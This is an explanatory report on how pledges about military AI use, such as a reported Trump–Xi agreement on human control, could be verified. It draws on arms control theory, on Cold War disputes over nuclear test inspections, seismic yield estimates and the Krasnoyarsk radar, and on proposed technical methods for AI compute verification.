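# Verifying pledges about military AI use and the separation of civilian and military functions

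## What is pledged about military AI, and what counts as verifying it?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan operations and guide weapons, and governments and companies have begun to promise limits on that use. Some promises concern what an army will do, while others concern who may buy a system or who inside an organisation may give orders to whom. The organisations that make these promises mostly work out of public view, so an outsider has trouble telling whether they keep their promises. The concepts for analysing this problem come from arms control, where states have long had to judge whether their rivals were keeping to a treaty.

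On 19 November 2026, US President Donald Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but he described the agreement more narrowly as he went on. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports him saying first that humans should take part in "any military decisions", then that AI should have no autonomy in "major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* also has the first two phrases, so the shift is Bessent's own and not a reporter's error. A drone that picks out one truck and fires on it has made a military decision, but hardly anyone would call that a major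 military operation, so Bessent's last wording allows a strike that his first prohibits.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is less detailed. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, what made an action "major", or how much human involvement would be enough.

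It helps to separate three questions: what the parties pledged, what an outsider can observe, and what follows from the observation. Suppose one of the two armies fires a missile and a foreign satellite photographs the launch. The photograph shows when and where the launch happened, but it would look the same if a colonel had studied the target for an hour, if he had clicked "approve" without reading, or if no colonel had been involved. It is therefore not evidence of either a breach or compliance.

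### Four kinds of pledge

A pledge here means any stated commitment by a government or company, whether in a treaty, contract, policy or speech. Pledges about military AI fall into four kinds, according to who makes them and what they cover.

- *A state limits its own military use.* The Shenzhen pledge is an example. Foreign governments have the strongest reason to check it, and they have to do most of their looking from outside.
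- *A supplier limits what a military customer may do.* An AI company might sell to a defence ministry on condition that the ministry does not use the system in weapons that fire without human approval. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each bargained with the US military over terms of this kind. The supplier wrote the limit, but the customer decides how much of its own work the supplier may see.
- *A buyer promises civilian use only.* Bessent described the H200, a second-tier AI chip from the US company Nvidia, as the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence. A Chinese firm that buys H200s and undertakes to keep them away from the army gives a pledge of this kind. The chip itself is no help to a checker, since it is dual use: it runs a weather forecast and a weapons simulation equally well.
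- *An organisation promises to keep two functions apart.* A state may declare that its civilian nuclear programme has no link to its weapons laboratories. An AI company may declare that the staff who test its models for danger do not answer to the staff who sell them. The thing to check is a relation between people: who manages, pays and can overrule whom.

These pledges depend on one another. If an army can take what it wants from a civilian company, that company's promise of civilian use is worth little, however honest its managers are, because the company cannot guarantee its separation from the army.

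### The steps of verification

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply with an agreement. Some specialists use the word more narrowly. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* uses it only for the final judgement, which political leaders make, and calls the gathering of data "monitoring". The wider definition, which includes monitoring, is more useful for AI because an attempt to check a pledge can fail well before anyone reaches a judgement.

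The whole process has three steps: monitoring, interpretation and judgement. Monitoring is the collection of evidence. In interpretation, analysts discard irrelevant or unreliable evidence, compare sources that conflict, and combine the evidence into a picture of what the other party is doing. Judgement is the decision about whether that picture amounts to compliance. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, describes the same sequence but starts with the wording of the treaty, which determines what analysts look for. Woolf also adds a resolution stage after an adverse judgement, in which the parties discuss the problem, explain their actions or correct them.

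Woolf treats the judgement as political. A treaty's wording may leave gaps and the data will almost always contain uncertainties, so officials have to decide whether an ambiguous activity is a violation and whether it is dangerous enough to act on. Past disputes support her view. In *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, Podvig and Woolf (2019) examined compliance disputes under three nuclear and missile treaties and found that success in settling them often depended on politics rather than technique.

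Verification does not require certainty. The United States has in the past called a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. UNIDIR adds that an imperfect system still deters cheating, because a state cannot know how long it would go undetected. However, a cheating state may pass a weak inspection and then present the result as proof of innocence. UNIDIR considers this rare, but it may not be for AI, where the available checks are weak.

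States gather evidence in three main ways. The first is national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and listening equipment, operated from outside the other side's territory. A state runs these with or without a treaty because it wants the intelligence. The second is on-site inspection, which brings people or instruments into that territory, such as visiting teams, observation posts near a facility, or sensors beside it. Inspection happens only by agreement, and *Arms Control Monitoring Regimes* (Anderson, 2024) points out that agreements carefully regulate the number and format of visits. The third is declarations, which are the parties' own statements of what they hold and where.

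Nuclear inspectors check a declaration for correctness, meaning that everything in it is true, and completeness, meaning that it leaves nothing out. If a state declares forty missiles at one base, inspectors can confirm that the declaration is correct by visiting the base and counting them, but they could still miss a forty-first missile kept somewhere else. Completeness is much harder to verify because inspectors have to search places that nobody has pointed them to.

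Treaty drafters can partly remedy this by requiring all restricted forces to stay at specified sites, one of the provisions Woolf lists. A single missile outside those sites is then a violation, and nobody has to count the rest. Software is much harder to confine to specified sites because anyone who has a program can copy it.

### Where AI sits in military work

"Military AI" includes some uses that are much closer to the use of force than others. Intelligence analysis is the furthest from it. Software searches satellite images, intercepted messages and drone video and marks what a human analyst should look at. In planning, staff officers use AI to draft options, schedule supplies or simulate how an operation might unfold. Target-proposal systems combine intelligence data into a list of people, vehicles or buildings to attack, and an officer accepts or rejects each entry. Finally, some weapons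 select and strike a target with no further human decision after someone launches them.

A promise of human involvement means something different in each of these jobs. An analyst who reads a machine-generated summary is involved, and so is an officer who approves sixty proposed targets in an hour, though it is doubtful how much the officer is deciding. Software can also be dangerous when it is used several steps before the decision to fire. If it wrongly labels a lorry as a missile launcher, people may die even with three humans between the label and the strike.

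AI is also a general-purpose technology rather than a single weapon that a treaty could name. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and so think a ban on all military use would be unworkable. States would have to prohibit particular applications, which are hard to observe. A "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one of the same type, and an observer who can see the sensors on a self-driving vehicle cannot see the algorithm that uses them.

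CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, narrows the question to whether a machine such as a military drone contains any AI, and which functions that AI could command. An inspector could, in principle, answer this by opening the drone and examining its chips and code. Intelligence analysis and planning offer no comparable machine to inspect, and the AI used for them may be a general-purpose program on an ordinary office computer.

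### Models, clusters and clouds

A *model* is a large file of numbers. A developer produces it by training, which means running large amounts of data through the system and adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. When Lamberth and Scharre wrote in 2023, training a leading model already took thousands of specialised chips working for weeks. Using the finished model for a single task takes far less computing power. The file is also easy to copy and share. Meta tried to restrict access to its language model LLaMA, but someone leaked it on the message board 4chan.

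A *chip cluster* is thousands of chips wired together in a building with heavy power and cooling equipment. It is the part of AI that a satellite photograph is most likely to show. The photograph can show a large building that uses a lot of electricity, but not whether the chips inside serve a civilian or military purpose, since the same chips could train a commercial chatbot one month and a targeting system the next.

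In a *cloud deployment*, the model runs on machines operated by the supplier or a hosting company, and the customer sends requests to it over a network. The supplier may be able to keep records of these requests and run a safety stack of filters, classifiers and monitoring around the model. If the customer installs a copy on its own computers instead, the supplier may see nothing after delivery. Cloud access also means that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, so the US Commerce Department's restrictions of 16 November 2026 covered overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, as well as shipments to China.

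### Opacity at three levels

Opacity means that outsiders cannot see who does what inside an organisation, or on whose orders. An organisation can be opaque to some outsiders but not to others.

The most familiar case is a closed state. UNIDIR observes that states differ widely in how open they naturally are, and that verification systems exist partly to get information from secretive ones. Where no free press or independent legislature reports on the army, a foreign government relies on satellites, spies and whatever the state chooses to declare, and may be unable to tell whether a nominally civilian laboratory is under military control.

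Classified networks hide how even open states use AI. These networks are cut off from the public internet and restricted to people with a security clearance. When a ministry runs a model on one, the public and most legislators cannot see how it uses the model, and the company that built the model may not be able to either. In this respect a democracy can be as opaque as a dictatorship, although its courts and committees have some power to demand answers later.

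Outsiders can read a private company's published policies and talk to former employees, but they seldom learn who won an internal argument about releasing a product. The law can sometimes force a company to disclose such information, but nobody can force a foreign army to do so.

These levels can combine. When a company supplies a model to a classified network, both the company and the ministry can withhold information from the public, and the ministry can also withhold it from the company. This secrecy is not in itself a sign of guilt. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that openness can reassure a rival but may also reveal weaknesses the rival can exploit.

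### A sincere pledge and a checkable one

Lamberth and Scharre use nuclear command and control as their example of a restriction that an adversary would probably be unable to observe. Suppose a government pledges that no AI will take part in a decision to launch nuclear weapons, and removes the software from its command posts. Its rival would see the same bunkers, antennas and submarines as before, just as it would if the government were lying. The government would have no way to show that it had kept its word, and the rival would have to base its belief on something other than what it can see.

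Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could prohibit all armed small drones, with or without AI. This pledge is no harder to check when a government signs it intending to cheat, because breaking it requires building, storing and flying objects that other people can photograph. However, the ban would also remove simple remote-controlled drones that may not have worried anyone.

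US law distinguishes whether an arms control agreement can be verified from whether the other side is complying with it. The U.S. Code's *§ 2577. Verification of compliance* requires the Secretary of State to report to Congress how far the United States can verify the components of such an agreement. A similar report on the Shenzhen pledge would first have to establish which of Bessent's three phrases the two presidents had agreed to.

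## Why is a pledge about use harder to check than a limit on numbers?

Between the world wars, the great powers limited the size and number of their largest warships without using inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and journalists could keep count. The same governments discussed limits on air forces but never agreed on any, partly because an aircraft factory could switch quickly from commercial to military production. A foreign observer could count the factories but also needed to know how their owners meant to use them.

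Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this contrast as one case of a general problem. Arming is expensive (about 2.2% of world output in 2016), and two rivals who both armed less could settle their disputes on the same terms and save the money. They think fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why rivals don't do this, is incomplete, because a government can show that it is complying by opening its bases to inspectors. With enough access, inspectors would catch cheating at once and neither side would need to trust the other. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why governments refuse this access.

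Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A team that searches a base for banned missiles also sees how the army guards the base and what else it keeps there, and the inspectors' government could use that knowledge in a war. An agreement must therefore reveal enough for the monitoring side to catch cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement, without revealing so much that the monitoring side gains a decisive advantage, which they call the security requirement.

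### Enough monitoring, but not too much

In the simple form of their model, state A monitors and state B might arm. Each round, A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or takes costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B chooses whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer, and then whether to invest secretly in weapons. The investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B admits monitors than when A relies on its own spies and satellites. B will resist the temptation to cheat if

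$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G - k$$

The right-hand side is B's temptation to break the deal. It is *G*, how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under punishment, multiplied by the chance of getting the weapons, minus their cost. The left-hand side is what B stands to lose. *S* is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is also the most A can offer B for keeping the deal. B loses it if the weapons appear, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. The factor δ, which is below one, discounts payoffs that arrive a round later.

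Raising τ raises the left-hand side, so there is a minimum level of monitoring below which B would cheat. There is also a maximum, because A's prospects in a war or arms race improve as B opens up, and beyond some point A would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, there would be no maximum, and Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

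How much monitoring an agreement needs depends on what it limits. Secretly building one nuclear weapon gains a state much less if it is allowed a hundred than if it is allowed none, so a ceiling needs less monitoring than a ban. Coe and Vaynman also compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Producing the material is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Turning it into a weapon is a small, quick job that an army can pass off as conventional explosives testing. To reach the same confidence, inspectors would need more intrusive access, including visits to many military bases, where the host has most to hide. A pledge about how an army uses AI is hard to check for the same reason, because the evidence is in command posts, software settings and officers' orders.

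Iraq is the most striking of Coe and Vaynman's historical cases. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting his regime. His Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding him, so anyone who questioned its staff about weapons might also learn how to reach him. The fear was reasonable, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

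Britain had reason to resist inspection of its forces in the early 1930s because its stocks of war material had run low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which relied on a British guarantee against Germany.

These cases are good evidence that governments worry about the trade-off, but weaker evidence that it prevented agreement. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. The trade-off arose in that share of arming, but may have caused much less of it. They also argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have admitted inspectors and the 2003 war would not have happened. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and might have continued even after inspectors had satisfied it about the weapons. According to Perry World House's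 *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, two rivals have to be open to a deal in principle before the design of its checks matters.

### Silos, fermenters and chip clusters

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have since used two variables to examine which technologies make the trade-off worse. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. *Integration* is how deeply a technology is embedded in ordinary economic and military life, which determines how much else the monitors will see. In Coe and Vaynman's model, low distinguishability raises the minimum amount of monitoring and high integration lowers the maximum.

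In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, contrasts two cases from this work. A missile silo is large, stays where it is and has a military purpose that a satellite can help confirm. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no standing inspection system. Daley attributes this partly to ordinary politics, including disputes over export controls and commercial confidentiality, but thinks the technology made those disputes harder to settle.

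The same two variables apply to the things that an inspector of military AI might want to examine.

| Object | Can an observer tell military from civilian use? | What else would a close inspection expose? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Yes, largely from a satellite | Little beyond the missile force |
| Fermenter | Only by examining its contents | Trade secrets of a brewer or vaccine maker |
| Chip cluster | No, only that the cluster exists and how large it is | Commercial, intelligence and military work on the same machines |
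| Trained model | No, since the same file can serve both | The developer's most valuable product |
| Organisation chart | Only by learning who really gives the orders | Budgets, internal disputes and security arrangements |

Daley places chip clusters between missile silos and fermenters in how easily they can be verified. Outsiders can find a cluster, as they can a silo. To learn what it is used for, they might ask for its chip inventory, network traffic and details of the work it is running. Those records would also show how fast the country could mobilise its computing power and which sites support national security.

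A trained model is harder to inspect than a cluster. Lamberth and Scharre point out that even if an inspector confirmed that a weapon carried only permitted software, the owner could update it as soon as the inspector left. The inspector also couldn't easily know how many copies of the model existed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a developer could keep a model inside a single data centre under strict security, but other states would need to verify that security too.

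An organisation chart may be the hardest of these objects to check, even though it is the easiest to obtain. A company or ministry can publish an accurate chart while a manager gives orders by telephone to people outside his department. To rule this out, an inspector would have to read messages, follow budgets and interview staff. The Special Security Office is an extreme example because the people who could have answered the inspectors' questions also knew the secrets that kept the leader alive.

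Vaynman and Volpe tested their variables on twenty-four weapons technologies from the modern era. They found almost no agreements, except the biological weapons treaty, on technologies that were both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, such as drones and cyber weapons. They expect military AI to belong to this group. The group contains only five technologies, however, so the pattern is a reason for caution but too little evidence for a general rule.

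Military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier to distinguish over time. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and for space flight. By the early 1970s it was putting missiles in silos and using larger, different rockets for space launches, so American analysts could tell the two programmes apart. Nothing comparable is making military chip clusters look different from civilian ones.

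States have often avoided checking use by limiting an object they can count. Lamberth and Scharre note that several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile, even though the concern was the nuclear warheads on them, because a ban on only nuclear-armed missiles would have been harder to verify. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) attributes the emphasis on missiles and bombers partly to the difficulty of examining a warhead without learning its design.

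The nearest AI equivalent to a limit on numbers is a limit on the computing power used to train a model. Daley considers this defensible for now but expects it to become less useful. More efficient methods may let a developer build a dangerous model within the limit, and some models gain new abilities from extra computation after training. Even a perfect count of training runs would not show whether an officer had approved a strike.

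Some uses are visible because they end in an explosion, but an observer may still misjudge the intent behind them. At the start of the Second World War, Germany and Britain bombed only military targets, until German aircraft flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Lamberth and Scharre describe the bombing as a mistake, but Britain retaliated against Berlin and the restraint ended. With AI involved in the decision, a rival would have to distinguish deliberate breaches from software errors as well as navigational ones.

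### What a clean inspection is worth

Two illustrative calculations, with invented numbers, give a sense of how much an inspection can prove.

Inspectors who visit only a sample of sites can miss violations. Suppose a country declares 200 data centres, two of which are breaking an agreement, and inspectors visit ten at random. The chance that they miss both is 190/200 × 189/199, or about 90%, so they find at least one violating site only about 10% of the time. They would need 59 visits for a better-than-even chance of finding one, and 137 for a 90% chance.

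This assumes that inspectors recognise a violation when they see one, which is reasonable for a missile but not for a row of servers. If they recognise a violating data centre only half the time, they will catch the violation in ten visits about 5% of the time. And if the country does the forbidden work at an undeclared 201st site, inspectors will not find it even if they visit all 200 declared sites.

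The second calculation shows how much a clean inspection should change an observer's mind. Suppose the observer initially sees a 20% chance that a party is cheating, and the inspection catches half of all cheats and never accuses an honest party. Out of 100 such parties, all 80 honest ones pass, and so do ten of the 20 cheats. Ten of the 90 that pass are therefore cheating, so a clean inspection lowers the estimated chance of cheating from 20% to 11%. If the inspection catches only 10% of cheats, about what ten random visits achieved, 18 cheats pass along with the 80 honest parties, and the estimate falls only to 18%. Lowering it to 5% would require an inspection that catches about 79% of cheats.

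Repeating an inspection helps if each round has an independent chance of detecting cheating. Seven clean results from the weak inspection lower the suspicion to about 11%, the same level as one clean result from the stronger inspection. But if the cheating happens at an undeclared site, every round misses it for the same reason, so clean results after the first add no evidence.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms, as Coe and Vaynman do. They say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but a high rate would make agreements harder to sustain because a state might be punished even if it kept its word. False alarms are a serious prospect for AI because military and civilian work can look so alike. If the weak inspection also wrongly flagged one honest party in twenty, it would flag four honest parties for every two cheats, so two in three of the parties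 it flagged would be honest.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that building better monitoring, the natural response to these numbers, can backfire. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size and allow monitoring of it. He assumes that both countries want the warning this would give them, since he accepts that verification cannot make countries want restraint if they do not already.

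Suppose each side's laboratories supply brief, regular reports on how they have used their chips. A rival with good AI analysis could combine these with satellite images, power consumption and hiring records to work out when a laboratory runs its experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. It could also store the reports and reanalyse them with better software in five years. A government that foresees this will hand over less data, which leaves the rival less certain that the government is complying. Sceptics on the rival's side then demand a higher standard of proof, much as governments haggled in 1963 over whether a nuclear test ban needed three inspections a year or seven. Meeting that standard requires more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Daley concludes that each time this cycle repeats, a technically stronger monitor can reduce the room for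 agreement.

In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis reduces both the access needed to catch cheating and the access that is safe to give. Whether an agreement becomes easier depends on which falls faster. Daley offers a plausible mechanism but measures neither. Some Cold War evidence also points the other way. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites with making some agreements possible, because a state could check its rival without entering its territory. Daley's argument is strongest where monitoring needs data that the host has to supply, as it would for most uses of AI.

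Daley's main remedy is to make evidence of compliance separable from secret information, a property he calls filterability. The equipment and rules should keep inspectors from seeing anything else, because a promise to ignore it is not enough. The inspected party should also be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. American negotiators did something similar in the 1980s with a sensor for a Soviet missile factory, which showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

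Daley also wants the parties to agree in advance on which methods of cheating they will test for, and to have independent experts repeat the tests. A sceptic could still object to an agreement, but would find it harder to invent a new technical doubt whenever the two sides came close to a deal. Daley does not claim that any of this would break the cycle. He expects some leakage whatever the design, and he calls it conjecture that filtering could work for large chip clusters against a hostile state. The research he cites on minimal disclosure measured and reduced leakage in only six narrow tasks.

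### Checking without seeing the data

In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack, a researcher affiliated with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues more optimistically that computers can remove much of the conflict between proof and secrecy. One party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other sees only the result and evidence that the right program ran on the right data. Both sides can read the program beforehand to make sure that it does not keep or transmit anything else, which they cannot do with a human inspector's memory.

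This resembles an option that Coe and Vaynman consider, in which a third party gets full access but reports only whether the host is complying. They say it would avoid the trade-off in principle. In practice, a state may doubt that the third party is impartial, or fear that its rival has infiltrated the third party, as the United States reportedly infiltrated the inspectors in Iraq. A program can't be bribed, but a rival may still be able to tamper with the computer that runs it.

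Harack points to a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which organisations inspected shared code and ran it on data they kept from each other. He thinks such methods could show that a state's civilian computing really serves civilian purposes. He thinks today's protected hardware is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it to keep state secrets from the United States or China. A system that could do so would take a few more years of research and might need a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. He and Daley therefore disagree less about this hardest case than their conclusions suggest.

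The strictest version of the idea is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a checker that a claim is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the general form of the claim, which is that some hidden data exists that passes an agreed test. For a military pledge, the hidden data might be a month's log of requests to a model, and the test might be that no request breaks the rules. But the proof would show only that such a log exists, not that it is the real log or the only one, so an army could keep a clean log for the checker and use a second system for everything else.

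Designers can make it harder for a host to substitute a false record. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes devices on a data centre's network that record what the machines are doing and immediately send the checker a signed digital fingerprint of each record. If the checker later asks to test a record, the host cannot swap in a different one without changing the fingerprint. This method only covers machines on networks that have the devices.

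Military purpose is also hard to test for. An exact rule, such as a limit on computing power, suits a mathematical proof, but whether a request served logistics or targeting is a matter of interpretation. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes using an AI model as the auditor. The auditor would read the private data inside protected hardware, answer a limited number of queries and sign the results. The proposal includes a proof that a hostile questioner could extract only about 80 bits of information per session. That is far too little to copy a model, but a single bit is enough to reveal whether a particular data centre works for the navy. Over many sessions, a rival could learn much of the information that Daley fears would leak.

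If such methods work, they will make inspection easier for the host to accept. In the sampling example, the host might then allow checks at all 200 declared sites instead of ten. Inspectors would have a much better chance of catching the two violators, but still no chance of finding an undeclared 201st site. A promise of human control is also hard to check, because no computer log records whether an officer studied a target before approving it.

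## What did Cold War disputes over verification show?

Seismometers can record an underground nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but in the early 1960s seismologists could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake. The United States and the Soviet Union were then negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and this uncertainty was a major reason they did not agree on one. In later decades the two governments argued over the size of bomb tests, a radar station in Siberia, an alleged poison in Laos and a cruise missile. Usually the observation was real, but they disagreed about what it meant or how sure a government had to be before acting on it.

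### Three inspections or seven

The United States claimed that the Soviet Union could break a complete ban on nuclear tests by testing underground, and that only inspectors who visited the site of a suspicious tremor could rule this out. A member of the US side recalled in an oral history from the diplomatic archive ADST (2016) that Washington "would not buy any plan without on-site inspection". The Soviet government claimed that the inspectors would be spies.

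Both sides had much the same seismic evidence. According to Goodby, a former US diplomat, Soviet scientists joined in endorsing a monitoring system after technical talks in 1958, and the governments came close to a test-ban treaty in 1960. According to TIME's chronology of the talks, the United States lowered its proposal from 20 inspections a year in August 1960 to seven in February 1963, while the Soviet Union offered three, then none, then two or three. At one stage, TIME reported, the West wanted at least twelve inspections, along with 180 permanent control posts around the world, 19 of them on Soviet soil.

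American sceptics thought the Soviet refusals meant that the Soviet Union planned to cheat, while Soviet officials thought the Americans were requesting more visits to gather intelligence. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had told Soviet diplomats that three inspections would be enough, but Kennedy denied this. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

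The Harvard Crimson argued in March 1963 that each side had tacitly conceded the other's main point, with the Americans accepting that a few inspections would be enough and the Soviets that a few might be necessary. Rough arithmetic supports this. If there were 100 unexplained tremors in a year (an invented figure) and one was a bomb, inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 3% chance of finding it with three visits and a 7% chance with seven. They would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but seismology alone could not determine whether three or seven visits were enough. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

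The negotiators settled the dispute over inspections without new evidence, by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. As the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, this removed the need for inspectors. They then took twelve days to agree on a ban in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could monitor the other from outside its territory. Both countries kept testing underground, and the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, found no decline in the amount of testing.

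### The 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate did not approve it for many years, but both countries said they would respect the limit. In 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation".

The accusation rested mainly on seismic magnitude, which measures the size of the waves that an explosion sends through the Earth. Magnitude *m* is related to yield *Y*, in kilotons, by

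$$m = a + b\,\log_{10} Y$$

Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. Seismologists obtain the constants *a* and *b* from explosions whose yields they already know, which were mostly American tests in Nevada. The US government kept its exact constants secret. Research published later put *b* at 0.75 for the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

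The Office of Technology Assessment explains why the Nevada formula misleads when analysts apply it to Soviet tests. The rock deep beneath Nevada is hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of the waves that seismologists usually measure. The rock beneath Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and transmits them strongly. The same bomb therefore produces a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan, by about 0.3 to 0.4 units. To correct for this, an analyst subtracts the offset, Δ, from the measured magnitude before working out the yield. If *b* is the same at both sites, the result is

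$$Y_{\text{corrected}} = Y_{\text{apparent}} \times 10^{-\Delta/b}$$

With *b* = 0.75 and an offset of 0.3, the multiplier is 10 to the power of −0.4, or about 0.4. A test that looks like 300 kilotons, twice the legal limit, would actually be about 120 kilotons.

| Geological offset | Corrected yield of an apparent 300-kiloton test | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 kilotons | Yes |
| 0.2 | 162 kilotons | Yes, slightly |
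| 0.3 | 119 kilotons | No |
| 0.35 | 102 kilotons | No |
| 0.4 | 88 kilotons | No |

The verdict changes at an offset of about 0.23. Two analysts with identical seismograms could therefore disagree about whether the Soviet Union had cheated because their corrections for geology differed by a tenth of a magnitude unit. Using one value of *b* for both sites is a simplification. Later published formulas give a slope of 0.81 for Nevada. Under those formulas, an analyst who applied the Nevada formula uncorrected would estimate a 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk at about 470 kilotons.

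The accusers suspected a political motive for the geological correction. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published in 1984 by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, held that the Carter administration had introduced it in 1977 to avoid challenging Moscow. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argued instead that a failure to allow properly for geology had produced false claims of cheating. The government may well have had a motive to prefer a large correction, but much of the evidence for one, including measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity under the western United States, was unrelated to Soviet bombs. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, several panels of seismologists had examined this evidence and repeatedly advised the government to increase the correction.

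Some accusers also pointed out that the largest tests at Semipalatinsk had grown about two years after the treaty was signed, and took this as a sign that the Soviet Union had first obeyed the limit and then broken it. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that tests there had followed a similar pattern before the treaty, and that the Soviet Union may have moved its bigger tests from another site.

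Random error made compliance even harder to judge, because if a country tests exactly at the limit, about half its tests will appear to exceed it. Depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but so did a similar number of American tests. Using an offset of 0.35, the seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues estimated that the six largest tests at the Soviet site between 1976 and 1986 averaged 150 kilotons, with the highest at 161.

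In 1987 a Defense Department official told the Senate that seismic estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, so a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading, because a 300-kiloton test would appear to be within the 150-kiloton limit less than one time in 40, and three such tests would all appear to be within it about one time in 64,000. The second figure holds only if the errors are independent. A mistaken geological correction would shift every estimate the same way, and a series of illegal tests could then appear to comply.

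To settle the question, the Americans needed a Soviet explosion of known size. A private environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, was the first to get American instruments close to the test site, under a 1986 agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up jointly staffed seismic stations near each country's main test site and publish the data. The two governments followed in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The American method used a cable in a hole drilled beside the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and scientists calculated the yield from the speed of the crushing.

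Seismologists could then compare that yield with the magnitude at distant stations, which confirmed that the offset was real. Since the rock had not changed, they could apply the correction to both old and new tests. That removed most of the case for a Soviet violation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the experiment with leading to ratification on 11 December 1990. But one explosion calibrates only the area around it, so a treaty that relies on this method must also confine tests to known sites.

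### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new radars for early warning of missile attack only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty.

Both governments accepted what the satellite images showed but disagreed about the radar's purpose. It stood some 750 kilometres from the nearest border, faced north-east across Siberia and closely resembled a known early-warning radar at Pechora. The Soviet government said it was for tracking satellites, which the treaty allowed anywhere. American officials answered that its position and angle suited missile warning much better. They disagreed among themselves about how serious the breach was, because some suspected that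 the radar would guide a nationwide missile defence while others thought it filled a gap in the warning network. The Soviet government also accused the United States of breaking the same treaty with new radars in Greenland and Britain.

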